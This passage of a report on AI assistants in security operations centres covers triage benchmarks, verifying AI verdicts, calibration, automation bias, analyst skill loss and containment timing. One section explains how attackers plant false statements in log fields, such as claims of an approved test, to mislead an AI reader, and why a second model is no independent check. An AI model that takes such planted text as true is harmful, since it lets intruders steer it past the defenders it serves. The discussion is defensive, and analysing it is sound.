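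Other triage tests are further from a working SOC. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used one set of 100 alerts, half of them real, and another of 35, five of them real. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms. But a tool with a false-positive rate of nearly 6% could still get a perfect score on 50 harmless alerts, and that rate would mean about 570 false alarms in the example above instead of 198. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a triage agent scored perfectly on six alerts, apparently including four real attacks, but a tool that catches fewer than half of all attacks could catch four in a row by luck.

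*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested two other parts of the work. The models answered multiple-choice questions about reports on what a malicious program did in a sandbox, or on the methods of known attackers. They got 23–34% right on malicious programs and 43–53% on attackers' methods. The marking was strict, because a question could have several right options and an answer scored only if it included all of them and no others. The models also date from before GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

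Deason and colleagues warn that scores on their benchmark don't predict performance in production, and they expect organisations to want test sets built from their own data. The benchmark doesn't test triage or incident response. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which describes a rival benchmark, objects that Deason and colleagues' questions don't require a model to extract evidence from raw logs.

In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), the AI has to search 57 tables of logs from a fictional company that has suffered eight simulated attacks, and answer 589 questions about them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average score of 0.606 out of 1. An agent earns part of a point for finding a step on the way to the answer, so this score doesn't mean it answered 61% of the questions correctly. Every question has an answer somewhere in the logs, so the AI never has to conclude that nothing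 happened, which is the right conclusion for 99 out of 100 alerts in the example.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026, comes closest to a full investigation. An agent starts from three leads, two of them harmless, and has to work out what an intruder did. Eleven models found, on average, enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that could be proved from the logs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found enough for 75.5%. Wang and colleagues generated the logs from published accounts of real attacks, and their main comparison used only ten scenarios.

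They also varied which logs the agents could see. With only endpoint records, the share of provable actions that the models' reports supported fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported with the full set of logs, even though the endpoint records alone could still prove them. Newly supported actions offset most of this loss. If a company collects different logs from those in a benchmark, its models could therefore have a similar average score but miss quite different actions.

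Public tests also lack much of the local knowledge that triage depends on. Tsegai and colleagues note that some alerts remain ambiguous until someone knows what an account is for or whether the IT department approved the activity.

### Checking a single output

Suppose an assistant reports that an intruder entered the clerk's account at 03:12, created a rule to forward her mail and did nothing else. It recommends disabling the account. The analyst can begin by tracing each claim to a log entry. She needs a login record with the right account, time and device. She also needs a record of the forwarding rule's creation and another that connects it to the 03:12 session, because the clerk may have made the rule herself.

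Checking an AI's claim about an attack often takes more than one log record. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 70.1% of the attack actions that could be proved from the full logs required at least two records. For example, one record might show that a numbered process created a file, while another shows which program had that number. The models often found such evidence but left part of it out of their reports. On average, the reports' citations supported only 25.0% of provable actions. GPT-6 Astra's citations supported 48.2%, although it had found enough evidence for 75.5%. A poorly supported claim may therefore be true, and the analyst should look for the missing record before rejecting it.

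Software can do some of the tracing by confirming that every cited record exists and that the agent retrieved it, which Wang and colleagues made a condition of a valid report. This catches invented records, but not real ones that the AI has misread.

The assistant's claim that the intruder did nothing else can't be traced to an entry, because it rests on searches that found nothing. The analyst has to check the searches themselves, which may have covered the wrong account or too short a period, or may have failed to run. Tsegai and colleagues found that one of their methods, which chose each search based on the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

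A team could forbid the AI to close an alert when all its searches came back empty. Across the five methods, that rule would have prevented 211 wrong closures but sent analysts 937 harmless alerts. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the SOC, but nearly one in five of the alerts sent to analysts would have been real, a far higher proportion than in most queues.

The analyst can also check a source that doesn't depend on the records the AI used. The staff calendar shows whether the clerk was away, and the device inventory shows whether the company owns the laptop. She can telephone the clerk, but an email would prove little because the intruder may answer it.

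Asking the same AI to reconsider is a poor way to check its advice. Tsegai and colleagues tested a method in which the model reviewed its own verdict, and the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In 74 of those 95 changes, the model had seen no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had. A second method, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 decisions and made 132 right ones wrong.

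AIDA's separate judge did better. It overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but all 31 were false alarms, and it didn't catch any missed attacks. In a smaller trial on other logs, AIDA missed one attack because the first agent's search returned only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted that incomplete evidence. An AI reviewer can spare analysts some needless work, but these results are weak support for using one to find missed attacks.

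Before a lockout goes ahead, the team can add a deterministic check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. The code confirms that the account in the command is the one in the alert, that it isn't on the protected list, that the hourly limit hasn't been reached and that the undo command is available. It can't determine whether an intruder is in the account, but it will catch a command that names another clerk with a similar surname, a mistake a tired analyst might miss.

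In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advises analysts to learn how a tool fails and to verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". For example, suppose a ten-minute check costs $15 of an analyst's time and catches half of the AI's errors. The average saving from each check is then half the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of an error. The table uses the missed threats from the earlier example, the costs from the break-even rule, and an assumed error rate of one in ten for isolations.

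| AI output | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Average saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert on an ordinary account | 1 in 8,707 | $50,000 | $3 |
| Closing an alert on a payroll or administrator account | 4 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $100 |
| Isolating a laptop | 1 in 10 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Isolating the payment server | 1 in 10 | $400,000 | $20,000 |

Analysts should therefore check closures on payroll and administrator accounts, and only occasionally sample those on ordinary accounts. A check involving the payment server justifies much more than ten minutes, and perhaps a second person. These calculations leave out the damage an intruder does during the check, which can make checking first the wrong choice in an emergency. They also assume that the reviewer examines the evidence and doesn't approve by habit.

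The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to check AI output against evidence and context before acting on it, and to watch especially for invented or misleading content. Checking every closed alert in the example this way would cost about $146,000 and prevent $125,000 in losses. The advice makes more sense for outputs that lead to a costly action or concern a sensitive account.

### Evidence that an attacker has written

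Prompt injection works because a language model cannot always distinguish the company's instructions from an attacker's words. Attackers can also mislead an AI without giving it instructions, by putting false statements in text they control, such as the subject or body of an email, a file name, or the user name entered in a login attempt. Logging software copies these values as written, so an authentic log entry can contain a false statement. For example, an intruder might use one of these fields to claim that his activity is an approved test.

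An analyst who traces an AI's claim to a record also needs to know who controlled that part of the record. If the AI reports that a login was part of an approved test, she may find a genuine record containing exactly those words. The login service writes the time and the record number, but the person logging in supplies the user name, so an intruder could have typed the words there. To find out whether anyone approved a test, she should check the company's own register of planned work, which the intruder can't edit unless he has broken into that too.

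A second AI that reads the same text isn't an independent check. Suppose a message planted by an attacker fools each of two models 10% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, it would fool both only 1% of the time. But the same wording may work on both for the same reason, so the figure could be close to 10%. Models from different vendors may help somewhat, though both would still be reading the attacker's words.

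AIDA has this limitation even though it hides the first agent's reasoning from the second, because both agents work from the same collected evidence. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may decide wrongly when an attacker has influenced that evidence. They present it as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions. The attacks in their main test were mostly web scans, so AIDA's good results are weak evidence of how it would handle planted instructions.

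At least one check before a disruptive action should therefore not depend on text the attacker could have written. The deterministic check meets this condition if it takes the account name and the protected list from the login service rather than the AI's summary. A phone call to a number in the staff directory also meets it.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns of model evasion, in which attackers shape their activity so that an AI misjudges it, without necessarily giving it any instructions. An intruder who logs in during office hours through an internet address located near the company may look harmless to every tool that reads the login record. Independent evidence about the device, or from the employee whose account was used, can still expose the intruder.

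### Whether a stated confidence means anything

Many tools attach a confidence to each verdict. Checking just the doubtful verdicts is safe only if the confidence is calibrated, so that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence turn out right. A team can test this by grouping the verdicts from a replay or parallel run by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. If only 150 out of 200 verdicts given with 90% confidence were right, the analysts should treat a stated 90% as 75%.

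The team has to count closed and flagged alerts separately. In the example of 10,000 alerts, the AI is right about 99.95% of the alerts it closes and 32% of those it flags. If it reported 98% confidence in every verdict, that figure would match its overall accuracy but badly mislead anyone looking at a flagged alert.

A calibrated confidence figure may still be useless. If 9,900 of 10,000 alerts are harmless, a tool that rated every alert "99% likely to be harmless" would be calibrated, but its rating would not help anyone find the other 100. The tool's confidence also has to differ between right and wrong verdicts, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution in human trust.

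One of AIDA's cases shows that an agent can be highly confident on little evidence. A user's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, always successfully and from the same internal address. The first agent called this an attack with a confidence of 0.95 because the logins were so close together. The second agent pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the judge correctly closed the alert.

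The second agent also rated the strength of each of its challenges from 0 to 1. The rating was at least 0.8 for all 31 verdicts that the judge overturned and at most 0.2 for every other verdict, including the seven missed attacks. Analysts who rechecked only the strongly challenged verdicts would have found none of those seven attacks.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how confidence and similar signals change analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. *PROVEX* (2025) presents a tool that explains detectors' alerts to analysts in security operations centres (SOCs), but leaves the calibration of its probabilities to future work.

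### Whether explanations help

An explanation might let an analyst judge a verdict without relying on a number. For the payroll alert, a detector could list what raised the score, such as the country and the unknown device. It could also give a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. For example, the score would have stayed below the alert threshold if the device had been familiar. A counterfactual is useful because it gives the analyst a specific fact to check. A language model can turn either kind of explanation into ordinary prose, which is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

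There is little evidence from security work. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment in which a security assistant's style of explanation affected how well people's trust matched the tool's reliability, how accurate their decisions were and how much work they had to do. The paper recommends counterfactuals and other detailed explanations for experienced analysts, and argues that an explanation should sometimes make people more sceptical. But the experiment used simulated tasks and a fairly small group of participants, so it can't show how much any style would help on a real shift.

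*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, finds that explanations are more useful in analysts' existing tools than in a separate display. Common obstacles are poor integration, delays during live investigations and formats that don't match the concepts analysts use. The survey also describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model extra information about network events before it writes an explanation. Analysts rated the results as more accurate and actionable than the model's ordinary output, but their ratings don't show whether they would have caught more of the model's errors.

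In an experiment outside security, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed wrong advice about 60% of the time whether or not it came with an explanation, which gives some reason to doubt that explanations help people catch errors. This isn't very surprising, because the same model often produces both the verdict and the explanation from the same records, so an error in reading a log can appear in both. The agent that mistook seven mail logins for an attack gave a clear, plausible reason. An explanation is most useful when it makes the error easier to find, for example by linking to the seven records and stating that there were no failed logins.

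A security operations centre (SOC) can test whether explanations help its own analysts judge AI verdicts. It could take 100 past alerts for which it knows the right answer, include some wrong AI verdicts, and show half the analysts the verdicts alone and the other half the verdicts with explanations. If the explanations help, the analysts who see them will reject more of the wrong verdicts than the other group does, without rejecting more of the right ones. If they reject fewer of both, the explanations have only made the AI more persuasive.

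## When reliance becomes routine

Analysts tend to check an AI most carefully when it is new. Once CyberAlly had proved accurate in the seaport exercises, the defenders intervened only when necessary, which Mohsin and colleagues describe as growing trust. It may also have been the start of a decline in checking. Until the AI makes a mistake, an analyst who has stopped checking behaves much like one who has learned when to check.

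Analysts check an AI's work less over time partly because they so rarely find an error. Suppose an assistant gives an analyst 40 verdicts a shift and is wrong once in 200, or about once a week. If she spends ten minutes checking each verdict, she catches the weekly error, but the work takes six hours and 40 minutes a shift. If she checks only four verdicts a shift, she catches about one error every ten weeks and misses the other nine. In between, every check confirms that the AI was right, which gives her an understandable reason to check even less.

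Checking the AI's verdicts less is sensible where a mistake would do little harm, but the habit can spread to verdicts on payroll and administrator accounts, where a check is still worth the time.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is a decline in how closely a person monitors a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. An analyst is complacent if she assumes nothing is wrong with the payroll accounts because the AI hasn't flagged them. She shows automation bias if the AI labels a 03:12 login "approved travel" and she closes the alert without checking the staff calendar.

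A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, and an error of commission when she follows its wrong advice. Writers disagree about how these errors relate to automation bias and complacency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts both as automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Their experiment examined what happened when an aid that had repeatedly worked correctly first failed in one of these two ways.

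A SOC needs to know which error it is dealing with because the remedies differ. Linking each verdict to its evidence may help an analyst reject wrong advice, but it can't help with alerts that the AI never showed her, which someone has to go looking for.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed that attention explains both. They found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. An analyst may therefore check AI verdicts well in quiet periods but badly during an incident. A SOC that tests her only in quiet periods will overestimate how much protection her review provides.

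The effort of checking an AI's answer also affects how far people over-rely on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of decision aids in medicine, which found that clinicians made errors by following wrong advice, and that the way the aid presented its advice and the effort of verifying it both contributed. It also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. Checking is often harder than that in a SOC. For example, to check that an intruder did nothing else overnight, an analyst has to repeat most of the investigation.

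### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in their reply to Kaber, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which run from 1 (more automation always went with better performance) to −1 (always with worse). More automation tended to help while the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51, but tended to hurt when it failed and people had to do the task by hand, with an average of −0.34.

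The loss was greatest when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. People who still made the choice themselves seem to have kept a better understanding of the situation. The five levels of autonomy do not reflect this difference, because an assistant that lists the facts about the payroll login and one that recommends disabling the account are both advisory. If the finding holds in SOCs, the second will leave an analyst less prepared when it stops working.

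These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. The ranks recorded only whether one degree of automation did significantly better than another, so −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed 34% worse. The figure for breakdowns comes from nine experiments, five of which found that more automation made things worse.

### From cockpits to security operations centres

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, and a SOC is one. The effects are therefore unlikely to be the same size in a SOC.

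In the breakdown experiments, the automation stopped and the participants had to take over, much as analysts in a SOC would if their AI vendor had an outage. But an AI that misreads a log keeps working and produces another fluent verdict, so nobody knows to take over. Analysts also get less feedback than pilots do. A pilot who relies on a faulty autopilot will usually find out during the flight, but an analyst who closes a real intrusion may never hear of it. Both differences suggest that routine reliance could be harder to notice in a SOC than in a cockpit.

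The conditions that encourage complacency also exist in security work, where analysts do several things at once and their tools are right most of the time. The CSET report takes its cases from cars, aircraft and missile defence, and its Tesla case shows how little warnings and knowledge can do to prevent complacency. In the first fatal American crash involving the company's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Shortly before that crash, Tesla's president had written that he got so comfortable testing the system that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers could ignore these too, and the US regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Analysts can likewise ignore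 a notice reading "AI can make mistakes" above each verdict, so it is likely to be a weak safeguard.

Kahn and colleagues also describe the US Army as biased towards the machine in how it ran its Patriot missile system, and the Navy as biased towards the human operator in how it ran AEGIS. They found harm in both cases. A SOC can create the same biases through its targets. If a manager praises analysts for the number of alerts they close, the analysts will learn to accept "close" verdicts, even if the policy requires them to check.

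Most research on automation bias in SOCs reviews earlier work or collects opinions. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* and warn that analysts may stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict the automation. They want tools to show their reliability over time, their confidence in each recommendation, and the options the tools rejected. In the payroll login example, if the assistant showed that it rejected "stolen password" because the device was familiar, the analyst could check the device.

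A later survey suggests that analysts won't be keen to review AI work, which is a problem for any plan that depends on them doing so. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, asked 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred to have either people or automation do the whole job and showed little desire for arrangements in between. Reviewing an AI's verdicts all day is one of those arrangements. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show that analysts do this work badly.

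On the security tasks in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some participants gave up correct answers when a language model was confidently wrong. Others ignored correct advice, often because the model sounded unsure. People were apparently responding to the model's tone, which is a poor guide to whether its advice is correct.

Researchers have proposed experiments that would show how large the problem is, but have not yet run them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, postponed because of limited resources and ethics-review constraints. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views, suggests that future work compare senior and junior analysts triaging alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. For now, the evidence that working analysts become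 complacent about AI comes mainly from other professions.

### Loss of skill

An analyst who rarely investigates alerts herself may become worse at it, and then worse at noticing when the AI has done it badly. Swimlane, a company that sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers in Britain and the United States whose organisations use AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, but 62% said it was helping them develop their skills, according to TechCentral.ie.

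In the same survey, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but nobody tested whether that confidence was justified. Analysts don't know about the errors they miss, so those errors can't lower their confidence. Only 48% said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. The rest may have meant that they would ask a colleague, which would be sensible, but the figure gives little reason to think that nine in ten would stop a bad recommendation.

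Managers can't count on complaints to reveal a loss of skill either. Among the 24% who said AI was limiting them, 91% were still happier in their jobs because of it. Swimlane recommends measuring skill growth separately from job satisfaction.

Direct evidence on learning is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, by contrast, participants who began with the language model did better on later tasks without it. Both findings could be true, because a beginner can learn from a model that shows her which details matter but has little reason to think when it gives her a finished answer. Results from a single study session are also a poor guide to how someone learns over three years of night shifts.

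Junior analysts have the most to lose, because they learn the basics from the routine alerts that AI now handles. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers worked as analysts in a SOC and built an AI companion that gathered evidence and drafted reports but left the decision to a person. They offered it only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, and briefed them on its limits. This avoided part of the problem, but it protects beginners only while they still have manual work to do. If the AI handles nearly all triage, the SOC will have to set up practice for beginners or hire people who learned elsewhere.

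### Drift

Drift is a change in how well a tool performs as the world around it changes. Attackers find new methods, the company replaces its login service, or the vendor updates the model. An AI that deserved trust in January may not deserve it in June, even though nobody in the SOC has touched it. Practitioners seem less worried about drift than they might be. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, they ranked overreliance above invented output as a concern and showed little interest in drift. But overreliance makes drift harder to catch, because an analyst who has stopped checking the AI is less likely to notice that it has got worse.

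Occasional checks detect drift slowly. Suppose an analyst rechecks 20 random verdicts a week, and a new login service raises the AI's error rate from one in 200 to one in 50. Over the next four weeks, she has about a 20% chance of finding no errors. Finding one would be only weak evidence that the rate had risen, because she would have had a 33% chance of finding at least one at the old rate.

Repeating the test with 40 planted attacks after each major change is quicker. If the AI caught 38 last month and catches 30 today, the team knows at once that something is wrong. But the set needs new attacks from time to time, because an AI can keep passing an old test while criminals move on to methods the test doesn't include.

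### Shared blind spots

When many organisations rely on one model, they can all miss the same attack. Suppose 1,000 companies have tools that each miss 5% of attack techniques. If the tools fail independently, a given technique gets past the tools at about 50 companies. If all 1,000 use the same model in much the same way, it gets past nearly all of them or nearly none. The average is 50 companies per technique in both cases, but criminals can choose their technique. They may be able to buy the product, try attacks on it until one succeeds, and then use that attack against every company that relies on the model.

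The same thing can happen inside a single company. Analysts with different habits are unlikely to overlook exactly the same things, but they may if they all read the same AI summary. An outside security provider adds little protection if its AI runs on the same model.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026), which examines language models' security decisions, recommends combining answers from several models to make the results more stable. Stable answers can still be wrong, however, and the paper warns that models may prefer widely recognised security measures to those that would work best on the network in question. If all the models have learned the same conventional wisdom, they will agree on the wrong measure. The paper therefore also recommends comparing their advice with the results of formal methods, which calculate the best defence from a map of possible attack routes.

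One tool can also miss a problem because another tool missed it. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether a language model that looks for flaws in software relies too much on an older code scanner's reports that code is safe. The same could happen in a SOC if its agent treats the endpoint software's "clean" result as proof that a laptop is safe. An analyst would then see two tools agree, although only one had examined the laptop.

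### Four remedies

The best-supported remedy is to have analysts decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce overreliance. But an analyst who investigates every alert before seeing the AI's answer saves no time. A SOC can instead hide the AI's verdict on a small share of alerts. If the tool hides its verdict on two of an analyst's 40 alerts each shift, she spends an extra 20 minutes, and after a month the SOC has about 40 independent judgements to compare with the AI's. The tool should hide its summary of those alerts too, so that the analyst starts from the raw evidence.

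An organisation can measure overreliance directly by planting errors in the AI's output, as the 2024 paper "Reliance Drills" proposes. With an AI that is wrong once in 200 verdicts, an analyst would have to go through about 4,000 verdicts, or 20 weeks' work, to encounter 20 real errors, and someone would have to reinvestigate all 4,000 to find them. A supervisor can instead slip 20 wrong verdicts on old, resolved incidents into a month's queue. If the analyst accepts 12 of them, her measured overreliance rate is 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

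Twenty planted errors in a month would also make mistakes about six times as common as usual, and an analyst who keeps finding them will probably check more carefully. The extra care is welcome while the planting continues, but it would make her test result better than her usual performance. The supervisor should tell analysts that some errors are planted and shouldn't punish them for missing a few. Otherwise, they may spend their effort learning to recognise the planted errors.

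Drills without AI address both complacency and loss of skill. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-understood way to prevent complacency, and its computer model of people working with automation reproduces the effect. This evidence concerns how well people monitor a machine, and doesn't establish how often analysts must work by hand to still be competent investigators after several years. A SOC can start with one manual session a month, using recorded incidents so that the slower work doesn't delay the response to a real attack, and add more if analysts' results get worse.

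Rotation has the weakest support of the four measures. Moving analysts between reviewing AI verdicts and investigating cases themselves should keep their skills in use. A new reviewer also hasn't yet watched the AI be right 199 times in a row, but she soon will, and she may not know that the payroll team always works late at the end of the month. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) proposes four success factors, including training analysts and regularly appraising the automation's performance, but rotation is not among them. It probably works best as a way to schedule manual practice.

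### When the alternative is no review

All these remedies take time that many SOCs don't have. A survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI that investigates alerts, found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. Only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. ITPro doesn't say how many people answered, and Dropzone has a commercial interest in a high figure, but the 55% is consistent with the 67% of alerts that went unread in the study Mohsin and colleagues cite. Human attention isn't reliable even when analysts are available. In *Humans and Automation* (2024), another review, Tilbury and Flowerday note that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts.

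Relying on AI can't erode human checking of alerts that nobody would have opened. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real threats. Its analysts investigate 4,500 alerts and choose them well, so they find 90 of the threats. An AI that catches only 60% of threats then reviews the other 5,500 and finds six of the remaining ten, bringing the total to 96.

The gain depends on the analysts continuing to check their own 4,500 alerts themselves. If they gradually come to accept the same AI's verdicts on those alerts, the SOC will find about 60 threats, compared with the 90 it found without AI. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, as analysts leave more verdicts unchecked, while the figures show that the team now covers every alert.

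Dropzone's Brett Candon recommends starting with an agent that can only read and collect evidence. Such an agent can't isolate the wrong machine, but analysts can still rely on its conclusions. A SOC that brings in AI to cover unread alerts should therefore count how many alerts its analysts still investigate themselves, and treat an unplanned fall in that number as a warning.

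## High-stakes decisions and decisions that cannot wait

Routine triage gives a SOC thousands of chances to learn how well its AI and its analysts perform. A major incident may come only once in several years, and bad decisions during it can do more harm than all the routine mistakes combined. Some of these decisions can wait days for checking, and others only minutes. High stakes are a reason to check more before acting, whereas urgency is a reason to check less, so they are separate problems even in a ransomware outbreak, which involves both.

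| | Can wait | Cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Tidying old firewall rules | Blocking one malicious address |
| High stakes | Choosing whom to notify of a breach | Isolating a domain controller during ransomware |

Removing a firewall rule that no traffic has matched for a year can wait until someone has time. An AI can list such rules for a person to approve, but letting it remove them without approval would gain little. There is a stronger case for letting an AI block a single malicious address on its own, because an attack may be coming from it now, and a mistaken block usually does little harm and takes a minute to lift.

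Notifying people of a breach is a high-stakes decision because a company can't take the message back, and leaving someone out may break the law. But European data-protection law normally gives the company 72 hours to tell the regulator, which is long enough for a lawyer to check the AI's draft.

A domain controller is the server that checks passwords and permissions across a Windows network. If attackers control it and the company leaves it connected, they may be able to send ransomware to every machine. If the company isolates it by mistake, staff may be unable to log in anywhere. Both errors are serious, and the company has little time to find out whether attackers control the server.

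Davis, in *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, sorts tasks on a different grid, by how well defined they are and how serious an error would be. When a decision depends on context and an error would be serious, as in incident response, he would use AI only to inform it. In his example, an AI sees unusual administrator activity, disables critical accounts and blocks production systems. Hours later, the company discovers that the activity was urgent maintenance during an outage. The danger is real, but the grid leaves out how urgent a decision is. It leads to the same advice for the breach notice and the domain controller, although an hour's delay does far more harm with the domain controller.

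### Costly decisions that leave time to think

The decision to declare an incident over can usually wait. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which attackers install on network devices that can't run ordinary security software. The backdoor often survives reboots and standard clean-up, and some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have no record of how such an intruder got in. An AI could search all those logs and correctly report that it found nothing while the intruder was still there. Someone has to judge how much the unsearched places matter, and another week of monitoring is a small burden compared with a second break-in.

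Attribution, which means working out who was behind an attack, can usually wait too, because the first hour of containment seldom depends on it. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company tracks more than 290 named adversaries and over 150 clusters of malicious activity for which the evidence doesn't yet meet its standard for a name. A language model that has read about the named groups can easily match an intruder to one of them, even if the only evidence is a tool that many criminals use. A public accusation or an insurance claim may depend on who the attacker was, but by then an expert can review the evidence.

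Ransom decisions depend largely on things the logs don't record. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups and login services so that victims must either pay or rebuild. An AI can help establish which backups survive and estimate how long a rebuild would take. It can't settle whether the criminals will keep their word or whether the company is willing to fund them. The criminals' word matters even more when they steal data without encrypting it, because a victim who pays them to delete the data can't verify that they did. This practice is growing, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026).

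Shutting down production can ruin materials or endanger people, and the plant manager knows things about the machinery that aren't in the network logs. If ransomware is spreading towards the plant, an AI might disconnect the plant network from the office network, provided engineers have confirmed that the machinery can run without that connection. This gives the manager time to decide whether to shut down production.

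All of these decisions suit advisory use. They are so rare that the AI can't build a track record, they are hard to reverse, and someone will have to answer for them to customers or a regulator. They are also rare enough to check thoroughly, since a full day's review once every few years takes little time overall. The executives should ask the AI for evidence and options, and write down their own view before reading any recommendation. Otherwise, a polished recommendation can shape the decision even though the AI has no authority to make it.

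### How fast attackers move

The time available for containment depends on the attacker. Three companies that investigate intrusions regularly publish timings. All three measure from the intruder's first access, but to different end points.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

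Palo Alto Networks reports that the "fastest cases" took 72 minutes from first access to the theft of data. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these are the fastest 25% of intrusions, and that the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. Most of the intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes.

Criminals who break into an organisation sometimes pass the access to another group. Kutscher, citing Mandiant's data, puts the median time to this hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of investigations. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds may measure how soon those tools arrive, and the damage can start much later.

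| What was timed | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a second system | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest | Criminal intrusions seen by CrowdStrike in 2025 |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter | More than 750 incidents handled by Palo Alto Networks, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Account takeover to data theft | Under five minutes | One intrusion seen by CrowdStrike between July 2025 and June 2026 |
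| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) | The 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations that involved a hand-off |
| Break-in to discovery | 14 days (median) | Mandiant's 2025 investigations |

The five-minute theft is the newest figure and the case that most resembles the payroll login. The attackers telephoned staff, took over an account that gave access to several online services, and copied data from them. CrowdStrike points out that such intruders don't need to move to another machine. Breakout time therefore doesn't cover these attacks, and a SOC that plans around 29 minutes could be too slow even if the average is accurate.

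The figures come from each company's own customers and cases, and SANS cautions that they reflect those companies' own view. Palo Alto Networks' sample consists of major incidents, so it probably leaves out many attacks that companies stopped early without help. All three companies also sell products or services for faster defence. Still, a large share of the intrusions they describe would be over before an analyst asleep at 03:12 had opened her laptop.

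Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. The median for both groups was 122 days, so spending ten minutes on approval makes little difference in these cases.

### The price of waiting for approval

The threshold rule leaves out the option of asking an analyst. Including that option means comparing the cost of acting at once with the cost of acting after approval. As before, p is the probability that the threat is real and C is the cost of a wrong action.

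If the AI acts at once, it does harm only when there is no threat. The average cost is:

(1 − p)C

Waiting can go wrong in more ways. If the threat is real, the analyst approves a share s of the right actions, but the attack does damage D while she decides. She refuses the remaining share, 1 − s, and the attack runs on and costs B. If there is no threat, she approves a share e of the wrong actions anyway, and each costs C. The review itself costs r. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

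p(sD + (1 − s)B) + (1 − p)eC + r

On requests to act, e is her overreliance rate and 1 − s is her underreliance rate, as those terms are used for analysts' reliance on AI.

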